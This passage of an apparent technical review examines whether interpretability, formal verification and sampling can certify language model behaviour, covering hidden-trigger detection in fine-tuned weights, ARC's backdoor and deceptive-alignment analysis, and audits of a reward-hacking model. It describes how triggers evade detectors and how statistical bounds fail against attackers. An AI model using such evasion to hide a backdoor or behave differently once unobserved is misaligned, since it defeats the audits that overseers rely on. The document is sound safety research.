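| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All synonyms | Rewritten |
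|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
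| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The paper's text emphasises drops of 73% and 95%, which match the worst layer of the worst case, GPT-2's sparse autoencoder. Most of the other drops are considerably smaller.

These numbers also don't show what happens when a person rewords a sentence. The box contains infinitely many points and the model has only finitely many inputs, so almost no point in the box belongs to a real sentence. The paper's main example has the same limitation. In it, a request asks how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, and four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B have biological labels such as "cellular processes & molecular biology". Ladner and Althoff present a synonym swap, such as "somebody" for "someone", as enough to remove all four, so that an auditor relying on the labels would let the request through.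 But the swap only helps define the box, and the search then chose a point inside it. They don't show that the sentence with "somebody" would fool the auditor.

A claim of absence, though, depends on the worst case. To claim that a dangerous feature never goes missing, an auditor needs a lower bound on the worst-case overlap, but a search for bad points can only give an upper bound.

### A proven bound on the mismatch

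Ladner and Althoff therefore also tried to prove that the replacement network stays close to the model everywhere in the box. For a sparse autoencoder, they look for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\|h - \text{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the box,}$$

which means that no single number in the rebuilt vector is off by more than $\delta$. For a transcoder, they compare its output with that of the feed-forward layer in the same way. A verification program pushes the whole box through both networks at once and computes a region that is certain to contain every possible difference. The program is sound but not complete, so the true mismatch may be smaller than the bound it proves. A search for bad points gives a lower limit, and the true value lies between the two.

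Ladner and Althoff proved a typical bound below 1 for the sparse autoencoder in an early layer of GPT-2. That is about as much as the model's own vector can change within the box. The bounds are worse in later layers, so much so that they think meaningful interpretation is arguably ruled out there. The mismatches that the search found also grow with depth, so the verification program can't be the only cause. They also obtained bounds for networks from the other four models, but with a wider gap between the upper and lower limits.

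Retraining the sparse autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer with a penalty on the size of the region of possible differences lowered the proven bound by about 90%. The autoencoder also became sparser, with about 14 active features per word instead of 74, although it reconstructed ordinary text slightly less well. But the bound started out very large. In a comparison of training settings, the retrained autoencoder's median bound was still around 50, while the boxes had a median radius of about 0.7. The guarantee therefore allows errors far larger than the changes that rewording makes to the model's vector.

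Some features can also be proved to persist. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value anywhere in the box. In the sixth layer of GPT-2, only two or three of the original top 20 pass this test, even after retraining. More may persist, but nobody has proved that they do.

Some of this instability may come from the model itself. Ladner and Althoff report that the model changes its most likely next token on 21% of the mildest rewordings. A faithful replacement network should show different features when the model's computation changes, so the low overlap alone doesn't show that the replacement network is wrong. Ladner and Althoff think it reasonable to attribute the low figure after retraining to the model.

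Each of these proofs covers only one layer, and only near one sentence. Chaining them through a whole model would require proving that the vectors leaving each layer fall inside the box assumed for the next, and at GPT-2's sixth layer the boxes are about five times too small. Even with such a proof, a network that closely imitates the model may have too few features to represent a dangerous feature, as Ladner and Althoff point out.

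### Finding hidden triggers in the weights

Looking for a hidden trigger is a narrower task than listing every feature, and three papers from November 2026 report progress on it. All three study fine-tuned models, which are made by training a base model further. The defender has the weights of both models and trusts the base model, so the defender only needs to check the difference $\Delta W$ between the two sets of weights.

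Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to name the trigger without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a certain word, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that word more than others. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method takes the vector $x_k$ that the token typically brings to a layer of the base model and computes how strongly the change acts on it:

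$$s_k = \|\Delta W x_k\|, \qquad z_k = \frac{s_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and spread of $s_k$ among harmless fine-tuned models. This correction is essential because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The raw scores of two unrelated harmless models had a correlation of 0.78.

The token with the highest corrected score was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, on two models with roughly 360 million weights each. One trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. But it recovered no triggers from two attackers who knew about the method (0 of 16 and 0 of 2). Khilar tested only models with at most half a billion weights, on a single artificial task. The method also seems to detect a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it, since resetting every weight it examined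 to its original value left the hidden behaviour working 97% of the time.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a language model as the reviewer. A script summarised on one page how fine-tuning had changed the weights, listing the tokens most affected. The reviewer read this page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The hidden behaviour was to write code that contacts the wrong internet host. Among fine-tuned versions of a model with 270 million weights, the reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 with a trigger and 7 of the 320 clean ones. In a small check on a model with a billion weights, it flagged all 9 versions with a trigger and none of the 27 clean ones.

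Suppose a tenth of incoming models contain this kind of trigger. At Bulut's rates, a clean verdict lowers the probability for a given model from 10% to about 1.7%, which is useful evidence of absence. But the reviewer missed all 12 models in which the trigger changed a single character of the host name, and all 48 in which the fine-tuning came as an adapter, a small set of added weights. In cases like those, a clean verdict gives no evidence of absence, and a reviewer who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect can't tell which rate applies. Bulut did not test attackers who knew the method.

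Comparing the two models' results on only six example tasks worked at least as well. Given those results, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Access to the weights therefore gave the defender no advantage over running the model here, even though the example tasks did not contain the trigger.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods that translate the difference between two models into a ranked list of words. The largest model tested had four billion weights. The best method uses only the weights and an estimate of how later layers transform each direction. In 11 of 12 settings, its top ten words included one that names the hidden behaviour. Computing this score requires already knowing the word, so the score can compare methods but cannot detect an unknown behaviour. Every method failed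 in at least one setting.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like successful detections also appeared in the controls. A method may therefore find a phrase that the model learned to recognise but that doesn't trigger unusual behaviour, so someone still has to run the model to check.

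None of these methods would show that a model is free of hidden triggers. They also provide no information about behaviour that was already in the base model, which matters if a developer has trained the model from scratch.

### When defence is possible

ARC has studied the more modest goal of recognising a trigger when it arrives, instead of declaring the model free of triggers in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a game about functions that answer yes or no. An attacker chooses a function $f$ and then receives a random trigger $x^*$. The attacker produces an altered function $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

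A defender with unlimited computing time can win with a probability of at most

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The quantity $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions of the given kind can produce every possible pattern of answers. So the defender wins almost always if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, and may do no better than a coin toss if it is much larger.

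The winning strategy is to train several new functions on small random samples of the suspect function's outputs, then take a majority vote of the new functions on the input in question. The samples are unlikely to include an input where $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the new functions learn the original behaviour. If most of them differ from the suspect function on the input in question, that input is probably the trigger.

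For neural networks, $d$ is roughly the number of weights, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. A model with a trillion weights would therefore have to give altered answers on far fewer than one in a trillion typical inputs. ARC considers this plausible, because more frequent misbehaviour would show up during training and be removed. The exact strategy takes exponential time, though, and even an approximation requires training new copies of a large model, which takes a lot of compute.

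Some functions allow a much cheaper defence that uses their structure. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches an answer. Suppose the trigger reaches its answer after $a$ questions in the original tree and $b$ in the altered one. Every input that gives the same replies to all those questions also gets a different answer from the two trees. If inputs are random strings of bits, this is at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of them, so

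$$2^{-(a+b)} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad a + b \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a trillion, $a + b$ is at least 40. A random input rarely needs many questions in a tree of moderate size, so $a$ is probably small and $b$ must be large. The defender counts the questions and flags any input that needs unusually many. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences for neural networks but say that examples are lacking. They also describe a logical formula in which a trigger produces no unusual pattern at any individual step, so a defender can't always rely on looking for rare internal activity.

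The game assumes that the trigger is random. ARC's real concern is a model that behaves well during training and badly when it detects that training is over, and the inputs that reveal this aren't random. If training produced such a model once, new copies trained on its answers might turn out the same way. A defence based on the model's mechanism would be more likely to work against such a model too.

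Cryptography also limits inspection. Under standard assumptions, some models can contain hidden triggers that no efficient method can detect, either from the weights or when the trigger appears in an input. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that this limit doesn't apply to triggers that a model learns from its training data. If a model can learn to recognise a trigger through training, the rule for recognising it is learnable, and the cryptographic constructions require a rule that isn't. Methods like Khilar's could therefore still work on learned triggers, but the argument doesn't guarantee that any of them works on a given model.

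### What auditors conclude from internal evidence

Internal evidence is most persuasive when it confirms a suspicion. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe how Gurnee and colleagues audited two models trained to misbehave. One exploited flaws in the system that graded its answers, and words such as "reward" and "bias" appeared in its internal activity. In the other, which tended to write malicious code, the words included "secretly" and "trick". The auditors read this activity on prompts that brought out the behaviour, so they already knew where to look.

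Bulut describes a broader audit, in which two frontier language models examined 103 public models that nobody had tampered with for the study. The auditors could read the weights and run the models. One auditor flagged one model and the other flagged two, but one of them gave no verdict on 102 of the 103. Withholding a verdict is reasonable when an auditor has found nothing and can't say what its search would have missed.

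The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion about the largest current models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 400 times as many weights as the largest model in the trigger experiments. Khilar cites a weights-only detector that separated clean from tampered models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did only somewhat better than chance at 7 billion. When an inspection of one of the largest models finds nothing, the auditor can report which behaviours it looked for and how often the same method found them in models known to have them, so that readers can judge how much the result means.

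## What has been proved or certified about fixed networks

According to step 4, engineers can certify whatever they can inspect. They have certified many networks, including language models with billions of weights, but what a certificate means depends on which property it covers, for which inputs, and how strongly. The property might be that the model never prints a certain password. The inputs might be every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens, or ten prompts that the developer picked. The strength is either proof or a stated level of confidence. Weakening any of the three makes a certificate much easier to get, and no published certificate for a large language model seems to be strong in all of them.

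### The aircraft networks of 2017

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove such properties. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) state the usual form of the problem in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. The user supplies a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition describing unsafe outputs. The verifier must determine whether any input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second.

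An early success came in 2017 with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tells an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. Its designers had worked out this advice in advance and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. Engineers then trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Each has about 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

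Katz and colleagues checked these networks with a program called Reluplex. One property they checked was that the network never outputs "no conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The inputs are real numbers, so nobody could test them all. But these networks use ReLU, so, as in ARC's small networks, the output is linear for each combination of active and inactive neurons. There are up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex considers a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when it has to, and can often rule out a huge number of combinations at once. It proved several properties, found counterexamples to others, and ran out of time on a few.

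Text lacks two things that made this possible. First, an engineer can write the property down exactly because "straight ahead" is a range of angles, whereas a request for help with a crime doesn't correspond to any numerical range. Second, nearby numbers describe similar situations in the air, so a box of inputs is a meaningful set. Ladner and Althoff's proofs about replacement networks showed that this isn't true of a box around a sentence's vectors.

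### How bounds pass through a transformer

Verifiers for larger networks usually give up exactness. Like the program that Ladner and Althoff used, they push a box of inputs through the network, one operation at a time, and compute a region that is certain to contain every possible output. If the final region contains no unsafe output, the property holds. An unsafe output in the region may be a false alarm, because the region also includes outputs the network can't produce.

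The regions grow because the verifier loses track of how quantities depend on each other. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but a verifier that knows only the two ranges has to allow anything from −1 to 1. Attention makes this worse because it multiplies two uncertain numbers, a query entry $q$ and a key entry $k$. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, work with two flat upper bounds on the product:

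$$qk \le k_U\,q + q_L\,k - q_L k_U \qquad\text{and}\qquad qk \le k_L\,q + q_U\,k - q_U k_L$$

The subscripts $L$ and $U$ mark the lowest and highest possible values. The first bound follows from multiplying out $(q - q_L)(k_U - k) \ge 0$, which holds because neither factor is negative.

If $q$ and $k$ both lie between 0 and 2, the bounds are $qk \le 2q$ and $qk \le 2k$. At $q = 2$ and $k = 0$, the true product is 0, but the first bound allows 4. The second bound is exact there, but it allows 4 at $q = 0$ and $k = 2$, where the true product is also 0. Taking the smaller of the two bounds at each point would be tighter, but the resulting surface is bent, and the number of flat pieces would grow exponentially as the verifier moved through the network. An earlier method always used the first bound. Liu and colleagues let an optimiser choose a weighted average of the two for each product.

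Tests of the new method covered 1,400 verification tasks on models with one to six layers that classify reviews as positive or negative. Each certificate guarantees that the model's verdict stays the same if one word's vector moves by at most a given distance. The new method certified about the same distance as the old one for one-layer models, but up to 3.6 times the distance for six-layer models. The choice of bounds matters more in deeper models because each layer starts from the previous layer's oversized region.

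A verifier can recover some precision by using facts about the architecture. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the attention shares of all positions sum to 1. Suppose the first position receives a share between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. From the ranges alone, the first two could tie at 0.5. But the first and third together receive at least 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second. The first position therefore leads the second by at least 0.2.

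With this and other techniques, they certified which token a given attention operation, or head, in GPT-2 attends to most. In the first layer of the 124-million-weight version, they succeeded in 70.2% of cases, and an attack search had shown that at most 72.7% were possible. In the second layer, they succeeded in 47.9% of cases, against an upper limit of 78.1%. In the second layer of the 355-million-weight version, they succeeded in 41.1% of cases, against an upper limit of 90.9%, and each sample took about 45 minutes.

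However, each certificate covers only the original text, because the vectors may move only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest single-token replacement. The results beyond the first layer also depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated by sampling and then multiplied by a safety factor. They searched 450 cases and found no counterexample, but because the error term was estimated from samples, the result is strong evidence and not a proof. The same limitation applies to their certificates for the whole of GPT-2, which cover whether the most likely next token stays the same. They obtained these for 45 of 50 prompts when they compared the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when they compared the entire vocabulary.

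The method is probably more useful for testing explanations. Earlier researchers gave two heads in GPT-2's first layer the same label because both attend to repeated names. Under tiny changes to the vectors, one head kept its pattern in all 60 test sentences, while the other kept it in only one. The shared label was based on ordinary runs of the model and did not reflect this difference.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

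In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network reduces the computation needed to prove something about it. They trained 151 copies of a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each copy has about 8,300 weights, and there are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. They certified average accuracy over all inputs.

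In the trained models, raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 63 gets roughly 40 times as much attention as 60. The models then copy whatever they attend to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that computes a number from the weights. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights whatever, this number never exceeds the true accuracy. Running the program on a particular model then certifies that model, and the number of operations it needs serves as the length of the proof. Gross and colleagues compared 102 such strategies, including these:

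| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Treat attention and copying separately, and check lists with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the errors | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. This is impressive for step 4 because it shows that understanding can replace most of the enumeration. It looks less impressive as a safety guarantee, because the models are wrong on 0.08% of inputs and the second proof allows errors on up to 4.7%, almost sixty times as many.

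The loss comes from the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. These parts have small effects that look like noise, and the proof must cover the case where they combine in the most harmful way. If 100 small errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof with no information about the signs has to allow for 100. Because a proof can't rely on such errors mostly canceling, as ARC's estimates can, it needs a more complete explanation than an estimate of the same quantity.

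Across the strategies, shorter proofs required and provided more understanding of the model, and explanations that matched the model better gave tighter bounds. *Compact Proofs* therefore also offers a way to grade explanations, because a vague or mistaken one will give a poor bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this approach for explanations that researchers obtained by other methods.

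### Circuits with guarantees

A less ambitious goal is to prove that a circuit, a small part of a network, reproduces the whole network's output. Researchers usually find circuits by removing components (replacing their activity with a constant such as zero) and checking on sample inputs that the output hardly changes.

Hadad and colleagues replaced the samples with proof. They joined the full network and the candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then had a verifier confirm that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance for every image in a small region around each test image. Their procedure removes a component only if the verifier confirms that the smaller circuit still passes. They compared it with the usual method on four sets of images:

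| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average circuit size, sampled and proven | Time, sampled and proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 seconds and 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 seconds and 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 seconds and 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

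The proven circuits hold in every case by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits. Most of the sampled circuits fail on some input very close to the images used to find them. A circuit can also seem as small as possible when it isn't. Removing any one of three components may break it, while removing two of them together leaves it intact because those two cancel each other out.

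These networks are all small image classifiers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are too limited for state-of-the-art models. The results suggest that agreement on sample prompts is weak evidence that a circuit will match its model on other prompts, but they don't show that published circuits in language models are wrong.

### Errors that multiply from layer to layer

Gross and colleagues had to design proofs by hand for one task and one layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes this manual work as the main obstacle to applying compact proofs to larger models, and tries to remove it with a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a replacement network that reads a model's internal activity at many layers and describes it all with a single list of features. In principle, a standard recipe could turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model.

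The recipe limits the error one layer at a time. Let $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ be the largest error in the crosscoder's description of layer $l-1$. The next layer can stretch this error by at most a factor $K_l$, called its Lipschitz constant, and the crosscoder adds a new error $\delta_l$ because its features don't follow the layer's computation exactly. So

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

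In tests on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the bound for the full model was too loose to guarantee anything, but the bounds within a single feed-forward layer were somewhat informative. Much of $\delta_l$ comes from features that act on the same neuron at once. Retraining the crosscoder with a penalty on such overlaps raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, so tighter bounds may be possible.

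Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, works with models of up to three billion weights and proves a general version of the same rule. Suppose we replace every block of a transformer with a substitute, where a block is one attention operation and the feed-forward layer after it. If substitute $i$ differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon_i$ and each block $j$ stretches differences by at most $L_j$, the outputs of the two models differ by at most

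$$\sum_{i} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j.$$

With three blocks, errors of 0.01 and stretching factors of 2, this gives 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, has confirmed the theorem.

The theorem is correct, but its assumptions are hard to satisfy. Andric calculated upper limits on the stretching factors of five of the 22 blocks in TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion weights. These limits ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. If every block had a factor of 200,000, an error of 0.002 in the first block alone would allow a difference of more than $10^{108}$ at the output, whereas the largest difference in the experiment was 2.13.

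The errors $\varepsilon_i$ were also measured, on ten prompts with 251 tokens in total, whereas Andric's theorem requires a limit that holds for all inputs. The basic test for GPT-2 used two prompts, and the test for Llama-3.2-3B, the model with three billion weights, covered three blocks. To pass, a block's substitute must reproduce its output almost exactly on at least 94% of the tokens in these prompts and meet other conditions. The substitutes were copies of the original blocks with the same weights in a different file format, so close agreement is little evidence about whether a simpler block could replace an original.

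Andric describes the certificates as summaries that anyone can replay, not as guarantees about future inputs. Each certificate contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, so an auditor can confirm that a reported measurement belongs to these exact weights.

### Proving that some text has no effect

One kind of proof covers a large number of real prompts. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) look for a fixed text that makes the rest of the prompt irrelevant. Their algorithm takes a trained model, a fixed beginning, a fixed last token and a limit on the length of the text in between. If it succeeds, it proves that the model's most likely next token is the same for every middle text within that limit.

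The algorithm first calculates an upper limit on how much the middle can change the score of any token in the vocabulary. The middle can influence the result only through the attention it receives, and a long fixed text takes most of the attention. The algorithm then measures the top-scoring token's lead over the runner-up. If the lead is 4 and no score can change by as much as 2, the top-scoring token will stay the same.

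The experiments used a transformer with one layer and vectors of 512 numbers. The middle was restricted to reorderings of a passage from *Hamlet* or of a sentence by Hemingway. Some fixed beginnings of up to 500 tokens provably made the order irrelevant. The *Hamlet* passage alone has more than $10^{20}$ different orderings, too many to check by running the model on each one.

A developer could use such a proof to show that a customer's file name cannot affect a decision. An auditor could use one to find out whether a long message from a user can make a model ignore part of its instructions. But Stambler and colleagues say that their bounds for models with more than one layer are too loose to be useful.

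### Certificates from random samples

A tester can certify a model's behaviour by sampling, even when the internal computation is too complicated for a proof. The tester defines a probability distribution over prompts, draws prompts from it independently, and counts how often the model fails. The certificate then bounds the failure rate on that distribution at a stated level of confidence.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such distributions. One example program starts with a set of harmful questions in which those with similar meanings are linked. It follows a random path along the links, asks the model each question in turn, and counts the conversation as a failure if any reply is harmful. The paper finds, with 95% confidence, that the four-billion-weight model Qwen-3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address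 under one distribution of adversarial prompts. It also finds that Qwen-VL, a model that takes images, answers safely at most 10% of the time when it advises a car turning right in the rain.

These certificates establish that a model is bad, which takes few samples. It takes far more to establish that a model is very good. Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

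$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 10,000 trials without a failure, $p$ is about 3 in 10,000. (The two-sided intervals that Chaudhary and colleagues describe give 3.7.) A model that fails at this rate would still fail about 300 times in a million uses. A single failure in the 10,000 trials raises the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000. The number of trials grows in proportion to the guarantee:

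| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record this long would turn up at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the model is safe 95% of the time. The tester also has to draw the prompts independently of the model's training, because a model trained on them may do better on them than on new ones.

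With three million replies, another language model will usually decide which ones are failures, and then the certificate is only as reliable as that model's judgments. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify such judges in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They studied five models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights that label replies as safe or unsafe, and adapted each one to new safety guidelines with labelled examples.

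PAC-Bayes bounds make it possible to use the same examples for training and for the certificate. This is normally a mistake, because a developer who can choose among many judges may pick one that fits the examples by luck. The bound corrects for it by counting the bits needed to describe the change that training made. A change that fits into 80 bits is one of at most $2^{80}$, which limits how much luck is available. If the judge makes errors at rate $\hat R$ on $n$ examples, its true error rate $R$ satisfies

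$$\hat R \ln\frac{\hat R}{R} + (1-\hat R)\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{1-R} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\left(c + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{0.05}\right)$$

with 95% confidence, whenever $R$ is larger than $\hat R$. Here $c$ is slightly more than the number of bits times 0.69.

For a description of 80 bits, $c$ is about 63. With 792 examples, the size of the smallest dataset in the study, even a judge that made no errors would get a certified error rate of about 8%. With the 300,567 examples in BeaverTails, the correction adds less than one percentage point for a judge that is wrong 16% of the time. The most compressed judges had certified error rates between 17% and 23% on this dataset. A tighter bound would hardly lower these rates, because most of the certified error comes from mistakes the judges actually make. Judges adapted in the usual way take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. They were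 somewhat more accurate, but the bound gave no guarantee about their error rates.

A judge can also have a low average error rate and still make the errors that matter most. If 1% of a product's replies are unsafe, a judge that labels every reply safe is wrong only 1% of the time. An operator would therefore want a separate certificate for the judge's error rate on unsafe replies.

Lamb and colleagues state that the certificate holds only if nothing changes between certification and use in the 

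weights, decoding method or system prompt of the model that writes the replies, or in the distribution of users' prompts. If the operator rewrites the system prompt, the certificate no longer applies, even if the weights of both models stay the same.

### What an adversary does to a statistical bound

A statistical certificate limits a model's average failure rate over the tester's distribution of prompts, but an attacker can choose prompts that are rare in that distribution. If a hidden trigger appears in only one in a trillion of the tester's prompts, the certificate can be correct even though anyone who knows the trigger can make the model fail every time.

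Ordinary changes in use also weaken the bound, though less severely. If no prompt is more than 100 times as common among real users as it was in the test, the failure rate is at most 100 times the certified limit. For the model with 10,000 clean trials, the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%. An attacker who repeatedly sends one rare prompt makes it trillions of times as common as it was in the test, and the bound then exceeds 100%.

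Attackers who don't know a trigger can search for one. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, someone who tries random prompts needs about 3,300 attempts on average to find a failure, and a program can make them automatically. A search that uses the model's replies to choose later prompts may need fewer.

Testers can include known attacks in the distribution, as Chaudhary and colleagues did. That gives a meaningful rate for those attacks but no limit for attacks invented later. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, argue more generally that adjusting a model's weights cannot by itself certify behaviour that depends on context, because no training procedure can list all the users, tasks and surroundings in advance. This claim is too strong if it applies to proofs, since Stambler and colleagues proved a property of $10^{20}$ prompts without listing them. But that property was the same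 for every prompt. When the right behaviour differs between contexts, the specification has to state what is right in each, and nobody has written such a specification for a general-purpose assistant.

### Whether AI-written proofs remove the bottleneck

Human labour has been one obstacle to certifying language models, since researchers designed the early compact proofs by hand for each task. If it were the main obstacle, it should soon disappear, because AI systems can now write difficult proofs that a computer then checks, as the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed in October 2026. AI can also help with specifications. Chaudhary and colleagues report that leading language models write correct Lumos programs without having seen an example.

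No one has to trust the AI that writes a proof, either. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), which certifies the software around a model, accepts a certificate only if Lean accepts the proof and a separate audit succeeds. But a proof checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, not that the assumptions are true of a particular model. Lean accepted the theorem in *BlockCert*, but the error values that Andric used in it came from ten prompts.

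Most of the proofs about transformers were finished and correct, but they also failed, because their bounds were too loose to be useful. The main problem isn't labour or computing power. In the proofs by Gross and colleagues that need less computation, the number of operations grows roughly with the square of the vocabulary size times the square of the input length. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro's vocabulary and million-token window, that is about $10^{22}$ operations, far fewer than were used to train the model. If such a proof worked for DeepSeek's model, the company would have enough computing power to run it. But these proofs lost about 30 percentage points of accuracy on a model with one layer, and DeepSeek's model has 61.

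AI would have to find explanations that leave much less unexplained, which is research into the network rather than proof-writing. It may succeed, because a machine search could find structure that people have missed. But Feng and Stiller's result on certificates suggests that some models may not have a short proof.

A more promising use of AI may be to build models for which good proofs exist. Ladner and Althoff retrained a replacement network for this purpose, and the penalty on overlapping features had a similar aim. A developer could in principle train a language model this way and have AI systems write the proof alongside it. So far, the experiments have retrained only the networks that describe a model, and it is unclear how much ability a language model would lose if trained this way.

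Even then, somebody has to decide what to prove. An AI system can propose a formal definition of manipulation, but Lean can't check whether the definition covers everything people mean by the word.

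## What prompts, memory and tools add to the fixed network

Even if a developer had a strong certificate for a frozen model, a product built on that model would call it repeatedly, with prompts containing text that didn't exist when the developer obtained the certificate. This casts doubt on step 5, according to which the certificate would carry over to the product.

### The deployed system as a loop

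Let $s_t$ be everything the wrapper has stored after $t$ rounds, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and the user's files. The next round is

$$p_t = B(s_t), \qquad a_t = M(p_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = U(s_t, a_t, o_t).$$

The wrapper uses a procedure $B$ to build a prompt $p_t$ that fits in the context window. The frozen model $M$ turns the prompt into a reply $a_t$. If the reply contains a tool call, the wrapper runs it and gets a result $o_t$. The procedure $U$ then updates the store.

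For example, a user asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. The first prompt contains the request and a list of files, and the model replies with a command to open one of them. The wrapper runs the command and puts the file's contents into the next prompt. The model replies with an edit, and then with a command to run the tests. The loop ends when a reply contains no command. A model in such a loop is called an agent.

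$M$ stays the same, but the system's behavior also depends on $B$, $U$ and the tool results. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) uses a similar description and argues that context management affects what the system can compute more than the transformer does.

### What unlimited memory changes

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine. It has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol, and the table determines which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Some Turing machines, called universal, can carry out any computation given the right program on the tape. Their tables can be tiny because the tape holds the program and its working data, however large they grow.

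In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023), a language model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, replaces the table of a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. An external memory stores the tape, the current position and the next prompt. Each state has its own prompt. In state A, for instance, a machine that reads 0 must write 0, move right and enter state B. The wrapper inserts the 0 into the prompt for state A, the model outputs these three changes, and the wrapper extracts them by simple text matching and stores them.

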